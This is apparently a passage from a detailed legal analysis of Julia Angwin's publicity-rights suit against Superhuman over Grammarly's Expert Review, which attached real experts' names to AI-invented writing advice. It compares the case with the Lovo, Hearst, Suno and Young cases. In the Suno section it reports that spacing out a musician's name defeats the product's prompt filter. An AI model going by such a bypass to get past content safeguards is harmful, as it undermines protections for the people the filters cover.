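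But the California claims may also fail if the court treats the wrong as a tort. In *Sondik v Kimmel* (2015), a New York man sued the television host Jimmy Kimmel over an edited video clip, bringing the same two California claims as Angwin and one under sections 50 and 51. A New York appeals court upheld the dismissal of both California claims.

The *Sondik* judges looked for the state with the greatest interest in the issue, according to New York Appellate Digest, and did not use the property rule. The editing had taken place in California, but they held that the plaintiff's alleged injury had occurred in New York and that New York had the greater interest in protecting its own resident.

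*Sondik* is close to Angwin's case, though Koeltl could find differences. Superhuman built a product in California and distributed it from there for months, whereas Sondik complained about a single clip. The *Sondik* court also recognized that judges almost always apply the law of the place where the tort occurred when a law regulates conduct, as a rule requiring consent before using a name does. Angwin could therefore argue that California has a strong interest in how a San Francisco company designs its products.

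Her own complaint weakens that argument. To show that the Manhattan court has power over Superhuman, she alleges that the violations occurred in that court's district, where the company used the name of a journalist living and working in New York City. Federal rules let plaintiffs plead inconsistent theories, so the inconsistency alone does not defeat her California claims. But Superhuman could quote her jurisdictional argument against those claims, and the two state-court decisions and *Rogers* also weigh against them. Angwin will probably lose both California claims on her own behalf.

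She might have done better in a California court. LaFrance describes *Downing v. Abercrombie & Fitch* (2001), in which a federal appeals court allowed Hawaii residents to sue the clothing company under California's publicity law. The judges reasoned that California had an interest in deterring misconduct within its borders and that Hawaii had no interest in limiting how much its residents could recover. But in *Lightbourne v. Printroom* (2015), a federal judge in California refused to apply the state's law to a proposed class of football players from around the country, because by then most states had their own publicity laws.

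Where a case was first filed can change the outcome even when a Manhattan court decides it. In *Rams v. Def Jam Recordings* (2016), a Danish plaintiff's case was transferred from California to Koeltl's court, so the judge applied California's choice-of-law rules and rejected the domicile approach. Angwin filed in New York, so she can't use California's choice-of-law rules.

The domicile rule matters even more for the other named experts. Schneider writes that the same feature could trigger New York law for one person and Tennessee law for another. A Californian whose name appeared in Expert Review could presumably bring both California claims. A novelist living in Maine might be unable to bring any of the three publicity claims and have to rely on Maine's law instead. Angwin has proposed a subclass of New York residents, which would fit the rule better, but she still pleads the New York claim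 nationwide.

### The fallback claim

To prove unjust enrichment, a plaintiff must show that the defendant gained at the plaintiff's expense and that it would be unfair to let the defendant keep the gain. Angwin alleges that Superhuman earned millions of dollars from subscriptions that included Expert Review, without paying the people whose names it used. She pleads this claim "in the alternative," so that she might still recover if her first three claims fail.

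New York courts have repeatedly rejected common law claims over the unauthorized use of a name. In *Lehrman*, Oetken dismissed the voice actors' unjust enrichment claim, quoting an earlier decision that the Civil Rights Law "preempts all common law claims based on unauthorized use" of a name. He dismissed their claim for conversion, the wrongful taking of property, for the same reason. He also thought the statute displaced their unfair competition claim, although Lovo had not raised the point.

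The rule follows from *Roberson*. Because New York's common law had no right of privacy or publicity, judges treat sections 50 and 51 as the state's entire law on the subject. An unjust enrichment claim would matter most if Angwin failed to prove an element of the statute, such as that Superhuman used her name for purposes of trade. Allowing the claim would then let her recover for a use the legislature chose not to forbid.

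Oetken noted one contrary decision, from 1988, in which a trial court let a fraud claim proceed alongside a claim under section 51. That decision offers Angwin little help because fraud involves deceiving the plaintiff, whereas her fallback claim concerns the same use of her name as her statutory claim.

California law is more favorable to Angwin on this point. Section 3344 expressly adds to other legal remedies instead of replacing them, although California courts have disagreed about whether unjust enrichment is an independent claim. Her complaint does not identify which state's law governs her unjust enrichment claim. If New York law applies to her publicity claims, it will probably apply to this claim too, and Koeltl is likely to dismiss the claim.

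### Dead writers

Expert Review also used the names of dead people, including the astronomer Carl Sagan and the feminist writer bell hooks. Sections 50 and 51 do not protect them, and neither does section 3344. Both states have separate statutes for the dead, but Angwin does not rely on either. The estates of Sagan and hooks would have to bring their own cases, and their rights would depend largely on where each person was domiciled at death.

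Section 50-f of New York's Civil Rights Law covers people who were domiciled in New York when they died and whose names had commercial value, according to Justia's *Right of Publicity* (2022). The right lasts 40 years. The statute took effect in May 2021 and, as originally passed, applied only to people who died on or after its effective date.

Sagan died in a Seattle hospital in 1996, but had long lived in Ithaca, New York, where he taught at Cornell University. If Ithaca was still his domicile, he probably died about 25 years too early for New York's statute to cover his estate. The legislature amended section 50-f in December 2025, but according to Schneider, the change concerned digital replicas of dead performers. The statute's definition of a performer covers acting, singing, dancing and playing a musical instrument, so it does not include an astronomer.

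Section 3344.1 of California's Civil Code protects a dead person's name for 70 years, and its main prohibition, as reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 1836*, does not contain the word "knowingly." But federal courts have tied this right to domicile as well. LaFrance recounts how the estate of Diana, Princess of Wales, tried to use California's law against a company selling merchandise with her name and picture. The claim failed because she had been domiciled in the United Kingdom, which recognized no such right.

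Marilyn Monroe's heirs met a similar obstacle. For decades, her executor had maintained that she was domiciled in New York, which helped the estate avoid California taxes. When the heirs later tried to claim California's publicity right, the courts held them to the earlier position. They lost because New York had no publicity right after death that could apply to Monroe. Sagan's estate would face the same problem if he was domiciled in New York when he died.

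Sagan's estate might do better in Indiana or Washington. LaFrance reports that both states' statutes protect living and dead people regardless of domicile. In 2012, Indiana made explicit that its law covers people who died before it was enacted. If Expert Review had users in those states, the estate might have a claim over what those users saw, although some federal courts have been reluctant to depart from the domicile rule.

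The estate of bell hooks may have a simpler claim. She lived and taught in Berea, Kentucky, and died there in December 2021. For 50 years after a public figure's death, Section 391.170 of the Kentucky Revised Statutes forbids using the person's name for commercial profit without written consent from the estate's executor or administrator. Under *Southeast Bank*, a New York court should apply that law if hooks was domiciled in Kentucky. Her estate would still have to prove that Superhuman used her name for commercial profit.

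## Attribution, impersonation and commercial use

### The attribution defense

On *Decoder*, Nilay Patel asked Shishir Mehrotra what Superhuman should pay for using his name. According to *Sloppelgängers*, an essay on the interview, Patel asked three times in different words. Mehrotra talked about credit the first two times. The third time, he said that people who built their own agents for the company's platform should get paid.

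Mehrotra's remarks about credit amount to a legal defense, though he presented them as common sense. He argued that people who publish online hope others will use their work and expect credit when that happens, and that giving credit requires using a name. He said each Expert Review suggestion named a person, identified a specific work that had inspired it and linked to that work. He concluded that Grammarly had attributed ideas to their sources, as any product should, and had not impersonated anyone.

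Patel suggested a different defense, that Grammarly had never generated Angwin's name until she went looking for it. Mehrotra told The Verge that the company's core argument would instead be that Expert Review was "normal attribution of content on the internet."

He also warned that treating every reference to someone's work as a use of their name would "break the internet" and Patel's business with it, because journalists constantly name people who have not given permission. Patel pointed out that The Verge makes its guests sign a release. Mehrotra replied that Patel had talked about him on the show before he was a guest.

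Patel, a former copyright lawyer, thought Mehrotra was answering an accusation of impersonation that Angwin had not made. Her claims rest on laws against using a person's name commercially without consent, which a company can do without pretending to be anyone. The history of New York's statute supports him. The legislature wrote it to stop what the milling company in *Roberson* had done, and that company had not impersonated anyone. A plaintiff suing under the statute does not have to show that the defendant fooled anybody.

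Patel's summary of the law is too broad if taken literally, because The Verge is also a business and names executives in its articles without asking them. The New York statute doesn't prohibit this because courts exempt news and matters of public interest. That exemption protects a journalist who writes about Mehrotra, but it does not obviously protect a company that displays journalists' names in a writing tool. Mehrotra's argument works only if the two uses are alike.

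### Whether the credit was accurate

A name on a suggestion could mean that the person wrote it, that they had the idea, or that their work influenced whoever wrote it. Mehrotra claims only the last. When Patel complained that he would never give the headline advice that had appeared under his name, Mehrotra compared Expert Review to a podcast host who reads someone's work and tells listeners what he thinks it means. The host may be wrong, Mehrotra argued, but he has still drawn on the work and should credit it.

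Patel answered that the idea in that case is clearly the host's. Listeners who dislike the interpretation know to blame the host. In Expert Review, the short comment beside the text carried only the expert's name. Mehrotra's comparison fits the longer suggestion better, because users who opened it could read that a particular work had inspired the advice.

Even then, the credit was hard to check. A reader can test an ordinary citation by checking whether the cited page supports the claim. The credit to *The Vergecast* named the whole podcast as the inspiration, not an episode or a remark about headlines, and a credit that vague could be attached to almost any advice.

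The order in which the software worked also counts against the defense. Writers normally name a source because they have used it. Mehrotra described roughly the reverse. The model first recommended people who would be useful reviewers, then took their most interesting works and tried to produce feedback from them. Nothing in the procedure he described would have made the software drop a name if the person's work contained no relevant advice.

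Grammarly could have credited some of the named experts accurately. In his book on writing, Stephen King warns against adverbs. A comment that suggested cutting an adverb and linked to that passage would have credited King with advice he really gave. He might still have objected to appearing in the product, but he could not have said that Grammarly had invented his opinion. When Patel asked what Grammarly was attributing to him, Mehrotra could not point to anything comparable. He repeated that the suggestion was generated from Patel's work and conceded that it was bad.

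Mehrotra treats attribution and impersonation as the only two possibilities, but a company can also misattribute, crediting people with ideas they never had while making clear that they did not write the words. Most of the published examples fit that description once the user has opened the comment. Misattribution also defeats the purpose of credit. Patel said an invented suggestion gave him no benefit and might even harm him.

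Accuracy could affect the result of Angwin's New York claim, even though it is not an element of the claim. If Expert Review had given users reliable accounts of what experts had written, it would have resembled a reference book, and Superhuman could more easily argue that it used the names to inform people. Invented advice makes it more likely that Superhuman used the names to make the product attractive.

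### Cloned voices and the effect of a disclaimer

Two rulings from Koeltl's court help distinguish ordinary business from the commercial use of an identity. In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, the case about cloned voices, Oetken had to decide what counts as a purpose of trade.

Linnea Sage and Paul Lehrman had sold recordings through Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelance work. In 2019, a buyer contacted Sage about what he called test scripts for radio ads, which he said were for internal use only. She received $400. In 2020, another buyer paid Lehrman $1,200 for recordings, saying they were for academic research and promising not to use them for anything else. According to the actors, the first buyer was a co-founder of Lovo and the second was an employee. In 2023, they heard a podcast narrated partly in what sounded like Lehrman's voice, and found that Lovo was selling copies of both their voices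 to subscribers.

Lovo told the actors' lawyers that the voices were not popular, that sales were negligible and that it had already removed them. Mehrotra later gave Patel much the same kind of reply. The actors disputed Lovo's account, alleging that Lehrman's was the software's default voice and that both voices remained available.

Lovo asked Oetken to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether they describe a legal wrong. The statute does not define "purposes of trade," so New York courts give the phrase its ordinary meaning, a use that "would draw trade to the firm." Lovo had used Lehrman's cloned voice in tutorials and promotional articles. Oetken found it plausible that the tutorials made the software more appealing, attracted subscribers and helped keep existing ones. He did not consider low sales in analyzing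 this claim, and he ruled that giving the voices invented names did not protect Lovo from liability.

The ruling is also relevant to disclaimers. Besides their New York claims, the actors had accused Lovo of false advertising under the Lanham Act, the main federal trademark law. Oetken dismissed that claim partly because Lovo had marketed the voices as "what they truly are," synthetic clones of real people's voices. But this honesty did not defeat the publicity claims, and Lovo's boast that its clones were "practically indistinguishable" from real voices supported the actors' argument that people would recognize them.

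In its notice, Grammarly denied any affiliation with the experts or endorsement by them. This would likewise be most useful against a claim that the company had deceived its customers, which Angwin has not brought. The notice might reduce the harm to her reputation, since a user who read it would be less likely to blame her for the invented patient. But it cannot replace her consent, because New York requires written permission from the person named, and Grammarly wrote the notice for users, who could not give permission on her behalf.

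The disclaimer could even hurt Superhuman. Whoever drafted it knew that the product displayed the names of real people who had no relationship with the company. Angwin can cite that as evidence that the company acted knowingly, at least toward the experts as a group. The notice also called the references informational, but that label cannot settle why the company used the names, because a court would look at the purpose they served in the product.

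### The Hearst subscriber lists

Superhuman may prefer an earlier ruling from the same court, *In re Hearst Communications State Right of Publicity Statute Cases* (Abrams, 2022). Twenty subscribers sued Hearst, which publishes magazines such as *Cosmopolitan*, *Esquire* and *Good Housekeeping*, for selling and renting lists containing their names, home addresses and magazine preferences. The buyers allegedly included data brokers and companies that combine personal information from many sources.

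The subscribers relied on the publicity statutes of nine jurisdictions, including California but not New York. Most of those laws forbid using a name "on or in" products without consent. The subscribers argued that each list was a product and that their names were in it. They conceded that the case was not about publicity, but argued that the statutes contained a separate right against misappropriation, which applied even if the public never saw the names.

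Judge Ronnie Abrams dismissed every claim. She held that a company violates these statutes only when it uses someone's identity to promote a product separate from that identity. Hearst's lists contained only the subscribers' personal information. Buyers did not know whose names were on a list before they obtained it, so no individual name could have persuaded them to buy. She added that the subscribers' reading of the statutes would seem to forbid telephone directories.

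Abrams had to reconcile her reading with *Comedy III Productions v. Gary Saderup* (2001), a California Supreme Court case about an artist who sold T-shirts and prints bearing his drawing of the Three Stooges. The artist argued that he had not advertised anything, but the court held him liable because he had put their likenesses on merchandise. Abrams noted that a T-shirt is a separate object and that the Stooges' faces help to sell it.

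Another decision is harder to reconcile with her rule because it applied New York's statute to a business that sold a collection of identities. Clearview AI had collected about three billion photographs of faces from public websites and sold access to a searchable database of them. In 2022, a federal judge in Illinois allowed publicity claims against the company under the laws of California, New York and Virginia. Abrams distinguished that case partly because Clearview had never argued that the product must be separate from the identities in it.

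### Which ruling fits Expert Review

Expert Review resembles Lovo's product more than Hearst's lists. Grammarly showed the names to its users, and its suggestions could exist without them. A subscriber list would be of little use to its buyer without the names, but the advice to open with a sensory detail would still be there without Carreyrou's name, only less impressive. Grammarly used the name to promote something separate from the name itself, which Abrams found missing in the Hearst case.

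Superhuman's best argument from that ruling is that users did not know which experts they would get until they had opened the feature, and many had already paid by then. Angwin's name probably persuaded few people to subscribe. But Grammarly had used King's name on a help page, where prospective customers could see it.

There are two answers to this. Grammarly charges by the month or the year, so it must keep persuading customers to stay, and Oetken counted retaining existing subscribers as a purpose of trade. At least when the feature launched, free users began to see experts' names before they reached a daily limit on suggestions. Still, Angwin's case would be stronger if she could show that people who saw the names were more likely to subscribe or renew.

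The company could also try to fit within the Hearst rule by arguing that the experts' perspectives were themselves the product. But if customers were paying for Angwin's perspective, then Superhuman was selling her identity. That would undermine the attribution defense, in which the names are only credits for advice the software generated.

The comparison with Lovo has limits too. The actors had a market for their voices, and a customer who might have hired Lehrman could subscribe to Lovo instead. Few Grammarly users would otherwise have hired Angwin to edit an essay. Lovo also had no informational reason to use the voices, whereas telling a reader where an idea came from can be useful. Lovo did not raise a free speech defense, so Oetken did not have to consider one. Angwin's New York claim will probably survive a challenge based only on the "purposes of trade" requirement, but the Lovo ruling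 does not guarantee that it will survive other challenges.

### The comparison with chatbots

Mehrotra said that Expert Review did no more than the language models it was built on. Newton noted that anyone can paste a draft into a chatbot and ask it to edit the way he would, and it will do so without asking his permission, paying him, or including Grammarly's fine print about his lack of involvement. He still thought Expert Review was worse, but wrote that "the distinction is narrower than I'd like it to be." Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, the maker of Claude.

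His objection to selling this ability as a feature holds whether an employee or a model chose each name, because Grammarly supplied the names to users who had not asked for anyone in particular.

Other facts matter besides who supplies the name. In a simpler case, a user who tells ChatGPT to edit like Newton has chosen the name, knows that Newton isn't involved and will probably keep the result private. OpenAI charges the same subscription whichever writer the user picks. Newton would struggle to show that the company had used his name to attract customers, unless it advertised the ability to edit like him.

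A user might ask only for help with an article about privacy, and the chatbot might suggest, unprompted, consulting Angwin. A librarian might do the same, and few people would want the law to forbid it. But if the chatbot then invents an edit and presents it as hers, the software has supplied both the name and the false credit. A single exchange like this could look much like Expert Review, so Mehrotra's comparison has some force. However, a chatbot company could say that it had not built a feature around such answers or promised experts to its customers.

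Grammarly sold an expert review button that produced names whenever someone pressed it, and it placed those names where a commenter's name would normally go. The feature's resemblance to chatbots is a poor reason to excuse Grammarly, because Angwin's claim does not become weaker if other companies also attach invented advice to real names. The resemblance may be a reason to examine chatbots more closely.

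A ruling against Superhuman need not threaten book reviews, the sort of case Mehrotra had in mind when he warned about breaking the internet. A newspaper makes money from a review and names the author repeatedly without permission. But the author wrote the book, the opinions belong to the reviewer, and the review informs the public about a published work. The reviewer may even speculate about what the author would say on a new subject, because readers can see who is speculating.

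An editor who signs an agreement letting a company sell AI-generated advice under her name has no publicity claim, even if she never sees the advice and would be embarrassed by it. But her consent does not make the label accurate, and users might still believe she had reviewed their drafts. The scope of the agreement also matters. Lehrman had agreed to sell recordings for research, and Oetken let him pursue a contract claim because Lovo had allegedly used them for something else.

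### Why a style is harder to protect

Newton's deeper complaint was about systems that use his work without naming him. The right of publicity offers little protection against that. If Grammarly had given the same advice about sensory details but called it "investigative style," Carreyrou would almost certainly have had no claim under New York's statute, which does not mention writing style.

Copyright would not fill the gap, because it protects the sentences in *Bad Blood* but not the practice of opening with a vivid scene. Oetken dismissed the actors' copyright claims over their cloned voices for a similar reason. Federal law allows people to imitate the sounds in a recording as long as they do not copy the recording itself, and a voice is too abstract to copyright.

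While rejecting one of the actors' trademark claims, he warned that Sage's theory of broader protection might let her sue a newcomer whose voice happened to resemble hers. The problem would be worse for prose, because writers learn by imitating one another. A young reporter who had read Carreyrou closely might write scenes much like his, and a court would have no clear way to decide how many vivid details belonged to Carreyrou. A name raises fewer difficulties because it usually identifies one person, particularly beside a short biography, and a court can see whether a company used it.

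Under this distinction, a company can avoid a publicity claim by removing writers' names while still drawing on their work. This is the strongest point in Mehrotra's defense. He objected that many products use people's work without crediting them, and if Angwin's suit succeeds, it will give the companies behind those products no reason to start. But companies can still name their sources if they credit them with ideas they actually published, or if they ask first.

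Musicians are now seeking wider protection in a case against Suno, whose software generates songs from written prompts. The singer-songwriter Jason Isbell, David Lowery of the bands Cracker and Camper Van Beethoven, the blues musician Guy Forsyth and the saxophonist Eduardo Calle filed a proposed class action in Boston on August 31, 2026. They rely on publicity laws, including New York's and California's, and on an Illinois law about biometric data, such as measurements that can identify a voice. The complaint contains no copyright claim, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno in a class action*.

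Their complaint, *Isbell v. Suno, Inc* (2026), describes the results of prompts that contained only a musician's name. The prompt "Ed Calle" produced two songs titled "Ed Calle," both described as "latin jazz with a swinging mambo pulse" and illustrated with a saxophone in the shadow of palm trees. Other names produced songs that did not mention the musician. The plaintiffs call the name a "retrieval key" and say it retrieves characteristics that Suno's model has stored for that person. According to Complete Music Update (2026), they allege that Suno built this association by pairing musicians' names with recordings during training.

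Suno disputes this, saying that it does not use artists' names as a category of training data and that its filters block them in prompts. The musicians reply that putting spaces between the letters defeats the filter. When the filter did catch "taylor swift," Suno offered to replace the name with "Pop," "Country," "Country Pop" and "Synth-Pop." A publicity lawyer might have recommended replacing a name with styles, but the plaintiffs argue that the replacement proves the system recognized Swift, and that hiding the name does not remove her identity from the model.

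An article on FindLaw calls the theory ambitious because it does not depend on a photograph or a direct voice clone. The theory extends even to Calle, who plays the saxophone and so cannot rely on a singing voice. The complaint asserts that an instrumentalist's "recognizable musical persona" identifies a person just as a voice does. The plaintiffs say they do not claim to own any genre or style. But many musicians play Latin jazz with a mambo pulse, and the complaint does not show that listeners would think of Calle if they heard the songs without the titles. The results of entering only his name show that Suno's model associates it with certain sounds, but not that those sounds are distinctively his.

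Suno asked the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that using an artist's name to describe a style is protected speech (Klein 2026, *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment*). By November 30, the judge had refused, and 16 more artists, including The Chicks, had joined the case (Houghton 2026, *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*). The musicians still have to prove their claims.

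Angwin is asking a court to accept much less than the musicians suing Suno are. Suno's users type the names themselves, and the musicians have to persuade a court that a song can use someone's identity without naming them. Grammarly supplied Angwin's name and put it on the screen, so she could win even if a court eventually decides that a musician's sound is not part of his identity. If the musicians win, chatbot companies may have to worry about users who ask for an edit in the style of Casey Newton.

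## Other legal defences and the progress of the case

### The docket since March 2026

Angwin's suit is case number 1:26-cv-02005 in the Southern District of New York, before Judge John G. Koeltl. Law360's public page for the case lists one article, about the complaint, from March 11, 2026. Published accounts do not show whether Superhuman has answered the complaint, asked Koeltl to dismiss the case or tried to move it to another court. They also do not mention an amended complaint, a second named plaintiff, a ruling or a settlement. Any of these may have happened, because reporters ignore most court filings and the full docket is not free to read.

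Superhuman has probably responded to the complaint, given the deadlines in the rules of procedure. Angwin had 90 days to serve the complaint (formally deliver it). A defendant then has 21 days to respond, or 60 if it waives formal service. The latest possible deadline was therefore in early August, unless the lawyers agreed to an extension, as they often do.

A company in this position usually files a motion to dismiss, which courts can be slow to decide. The voice actors who sued Lovo in May 2024 waited 14 months for Judge Oetken's ruling. In her March newsletter, Angwin wrote that there is no public list of the named experts and that she hopes to get one in discovery, when the two sides exchange evidence. If Koeltl pauses discovery while he considers a motion, those experts could wait a long time to learn that the case concerns them.

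Superhuman could also ask Koeltl to transfer the case to San Francisco, where it has its headquarters. Angwin's allegations about the company's New York office and users would help her oppose a transfer. Judges usually defer to a plaintiff's choice of her home court, but less so when she sues on behalf of people across the country. As in *Rams*, the original court's choice-of-law rules would still apply after a transfer, so the move would not save her California claims.

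On the day Angwin sued, her lawyers knew of no other suit over Expert Review. The Authors Guild's *Authors Are Suing Grammarly* names only Angwin as a plaintiff, although its headline suggests several. The Guild, a professional organization for writers, supports her and has offered to help, but that does not make it a party to the case.

Mehrotra told *The Atlantic* that Superhuman would "strongly defend against" the claims. He has publicly explained only one argument in detail, that Expert Review was ordinary attribution. Superhuman could raise the defenses below, but no published account shows that it has done so in court.

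### New York's exception for matters of public interest

New York's publicity statute does not mention news reporting, but courts have exempted it by deciding that a report on a matter of public interest is neither advertising nor trade. Schneider describes the statute as binary because only written consent excuses a use that counts as advertising or trade. The public-interest exception applies earlier, when a court decides whether the use counts as trade.

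The leading case is *Finger v. Omni Publications International* (1990). Omni, a science magazine, published an article about research suggesting that caffeine might make sperm swim faster and so improve the chances of in vitro fertilization. It illustrated the article with a photograph of Joseph and Ida Finger and their six children, without asking them. The Fingers had taken no part in the research and had not conceived any of their children by in vitro fertilization.

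The Fingers lost in New York's highest court, which held that fertility was a matter of public interest and that a picture of a large family had a "real relationship" to it. They could have won if the picture had had no such relationship to the subject, or if the article had been an advertisement in disguise. Angwin's complaint quotes *Finger* on the purpose of the statute but doesn't mention that the family lost.

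The "real relationship" test is loose, which could help Superhuman. Angwin's reporting on privacy connects her name more closely to the draft about hospital websites than the Finger family was connected to caffeine. Superhuman could also argue that it does not matter whether it made money. In *Stephano*, the 1984 decision about a model's photograph in a magazine, the same court held that a publisher's wish to sell more copies does not turn an article into trade.

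Angwin's best reply is that Grammarly was not reporting on anything. An article called "How Julia Angwin Opens a Story" would fall within the exception, even in a magazine full of advertisements. Expert Review gave individual customers suggestions on their private drafts. The subject of a draft may have been newsworthy, but the customer supplied it, and the advice contained no information about Angwin that was both new and true.

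A New York trial court made a similar distinction in *Rosemont Enterprises v. Urban Systems* (1973), a case about a board game based on the life of the billionaire Howard Hughes. Although the game contained facts about Hughes and nobody doubted that the public was interested in him, the judge ruled against its makers because they were selling a game of chance, not informing people about his career. The decision is old and does not bind Koeltl, but a writing tool seems closer to that board game than to a science magazine.

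### Invented advice and invented dialogue

The exception also has a limit for fiction. In *Spahn v. Julian Messner* (1967), the baseball pitcher Warren Spahn sued over a children's biography that praised him. Its author had worked from published clippings without interviewing him, and had invented dialogue and thoughts. The publisher argued that this was customary in children's books. Spahn won, although an accurate biography would not have needed his permission.

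The parallel with Expert Review is close. Grammarly's software also used published material to supply words the person had never said, and the company also did not ask the person. If a publisher lost its protection by inventing flattering details about a pitcher's life, Superhuman could lose its protection by inventing advice from an investigative reporter.

But the same court narrowed *Spahn* in *Messenger v. Gruner + Jahr* (2000). The teenage magazine *YM* had used photographs of a 14-year-old model to illustrate a letter from a girl who had got drunk and had sex with three boys. Readers could easily have thought the model was the girl in the letter. The court ruled for the magazine anyway, because the column concerned a matter of public interest and the pictures were related to it. A false impression is therefore not enough to bring a work under *Spahn*, which now covers only works so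 fictional that they no longer serve the purpose of the exception.

A disclaimer may help a defendant here, although it cannot replace consent. Christopher Porco, convicted of murdering his father, sued the television network Lifetime over a film about the crime. A New York appeals court ruled against him in 2021, partly because the film opened with a notice that it was only based on a true story and ended with one that it was a dramatization. Superhuman could compare these notices to its own and to the phrase "inspired by." However, Lifetime's viewers could hardly miss the notices, whereas the short comments that Grammarly's users saw first carried none. The film was also a largely true story about Porco, while it is hard to say what in Expert Review's output, apart from Angwin's biography, was a true story about her.

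New York courts also excuse fleeting or incidental uses of a name. Mehrotra's remark that almost every name appeared very few times sounds like the start of such a defense. But judges consider the name's role in the work as well as how often it appears, and Grammarly put the name at the top of each comment.

Superhuman could also rely directly on the First Amendment, which limits every state's publicity law. It would first have to show that program-generated text is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the maker of a chatbot after her teenage son's suicide. The federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech. Expert Review seems an easier case, because it produced ordinary prose for people to read and people at Superhuman decided what kind of prose it should be. Even if the text is speech, however, it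 could be commercial speech, and Suno's First Amendment argument did not get the musicians' case dismissed.

Superhuman's strongest argument rests on *Finger*. It probably won't end the case at the outset, because Koeltl would have to accept, before seeing any evidence of how the company used the names, that customized editing is a kind of public-interest reporting.

### California's transformative-use test

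California uses a different test to protect speech, which its Supreme Court set out in *Comedy III*, a case about drawings of the Three Stooges on T-shirts. A defendant wins if it has added enough creative expression to turn a person's likeness into something new. The court asked whether the likeness was one of the "raw materials" of an original work or the "very sum and substance" of it. In difficult cases, a judge can also ask whether the work's value comes mainly from the person's fame.

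The artist in *Comedy III* drew well, but he drew the Stooges as they looked, and the court held that his skill served mainly to exploit their fame. Two years later, the same court ruled for the publisher of a comic book that had turned the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter into half-human, half-worm villains.

The court in *Young v. NeoCortext* (2023) applied the test to an AI product. NeoCortext makes an app called Reface. Knowing Machines, a research project on AI training data, describes the company as Ukrainian. Perkins Coie's *Reface/Off?* (2023) explains that the app's users can swap faces with celebrities in photographs and videos. Kyland Young, a former contestant on the reality show *Big Brother*, found himself in the app's catalog and filed a proposed class action under California's section 3344. He said that the free version, which watermarked the results, advertised the paid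 one.

NeoCortext argued that its app was transformative by nature because its whole purpose was to replace Young's face with someone else's. Judge Wesley Hsu would not dismiss the case on that ground because, although Young's face disappeared from the finished clip, the rest of him remained in the scene in which he had become known. Hsu left open the possibility that the app was transformative, but he could not conclude that it was from the complaint alone.

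Superhuman could argue that it added far more than NeoCortext did, since nearly every word in an Expert Review comment was new and Angwin's two-word name appeared beside it. This would be a good argument if the test measured the amount of new material.

The test, however, concerns how the use changes the person's identity. The comic book turned the Winter brothers into worms, whereas Grammarly presented Angwin as herself, a well-known investigative journalist, doing the kind of work that made her known. In *No Doubt v. Activision* (2011), a California appeals court considered a video game in which players could make digital versions of the band No Doubt perform other artists' songs in fanciful places. The court still held that the use was not transformative, because the band's members were doing what had made them famous.

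The question of where the value came from also favors Angwin. Barker, Newton and others thought the advice was fairly ordinary, which suggests that the names were there to make it seem worth paying for. But the test matters only if some California claim survives, and Angwin's own will probably fail because she lives in New York. It would matter more if a Californian expert sued separately.

### When copyright law displaces a publicity claim

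Section 301 of the Copyright Act bars states from creating their own versions of copyright. It displaces, or preempts, a state-law claim that meets two conditions. The claim must concern the kind of material that copyright covers, such as an article or a recording. It must also assert a right equivalent to one that copyright already gives, such as the right to copy, adapt or distribute a work.

One paragraph of Angwin's complaint gives Superhuman a possible defence. In it, she accuses Grammarly of using the experts' "publicly-available work to craft writing advice that these experts did not give." The part about using the experts' work resembles a copyright claim, and federal law would probably displace it if it stood alone.

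The experts might then have no claim. A newspaper normally owns the copyright in what its staff write, so many of the journalists could not sue over the use of their articles. Even an expert who owned the copyright would have to show what Grammarly or its suppliers had copied. According to Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025), Oetken dismissed the actors' claim over the training of Lovo's model because they had not alleged enough about how the training happened, though he let them try again.

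Angwin's claims about her name are much safer. A name is not a work of authorship, and copyright does not let anyone stop a company from putting their name on words they did not write. The second half of her accusation, about advice the experts never gave, therefore concerns a wrong that copyright does not cover.

The federal appeals court above Koeltl's slightly complicated the matter in *In re Jackson* (2020). The rapper Curtis Jackson (50 Cent) had sued his rival William Roberts (Rick Ross) over a free collection of remixes that included part of Jackson's hit "In Da Club," with Jackson's voice and stage name. Jackson did not own the copyright in the recording, so he relied on Connecticut's right of publicity.

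The court held that federal law displaced Jackson's claim, even though he had complained about the use of his name. His real objection was to the use of the recording, and the name correctly identified him as a performer on it. The judges noted that Roberts had not invaded Jackson's privacy, used his name in a derogatory way or falsely implied his endorsement. States have their own reasons for preventing those harms, which copyright law does not address.

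Angwin alleges roughly what Jackson could not. She says Grammarly made users think she was involved, gave them bad advice in her name and invaded her privacy. Superhuman would have a stronger defence if Expert Review had shown users real passages from her articles with her name attached, because the name would then have identified the author of a copyrighted work, as Jackson's did. But the invented patient called Laura did not come from any of Angwin's work, so Angwin's name did not identify the author of a copyrighted work there.

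The same court applied *Jackson* to California law two years later. John Melendez, a former member of Howard Stern's radio show, sued the broadcaster Sirius XM for using excerpts from old episodes to promote the program. He lost because Sirius had used the recordings themselves, and he had not plausibly alleged that it separately used his name to suggest an endorsement.

Knowing Machines reports that Hsu rejected NeoCortext's preemption argument in *Young*. The ruling is useful to Angwin because Young could sue even though the app used clips and photographs, which copyright plainly covers. He objected to the use of his identity to sell subscriptions, not to the distribution of *Big Brother*. Grammarly's users did not even receive a copy of Angwin's work.

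A publicity claim that avoids preemption can still fail. Crowell & Moring's *California Federal Court Trims Lawsuit Against Stability AI, Midjourney, and DeviantArt* (2023) describes another 2023 case, in which visual artists sued the makers of image generators. Judge William Orrick dismissed the artists' publicity claims because they had not plausibly alleged that the companies used their names to sell anything. Their main complaint was that the companies had trained software on their pictures, whereas Angwin can point to Grammarly's display of her name on screen.

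### Section 230 and text that software writes

Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996, largely to protect websites from lawsuits over what their users post. Under the law, a court may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The protection is broad. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* describes a suit in which customers accused Google of falsely advertising its app store as safe although it carried cryptocurrency scams. A California judge dismissed the suit under Section 230 because other people had provided the scam apps, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend their complaint.

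Section 230's immunity does not cover intellectual property claims, so a plaintiff can avoid it if the right of publicity counts as intellectual property. In *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), the television newscaster Karen Hepp sued after a dating advertisement on Facebook used her photograph. A federal appeals court in Philadelphia treated Pennsylvania's right of publicity as intellectual property and allowed her claim to proceed.

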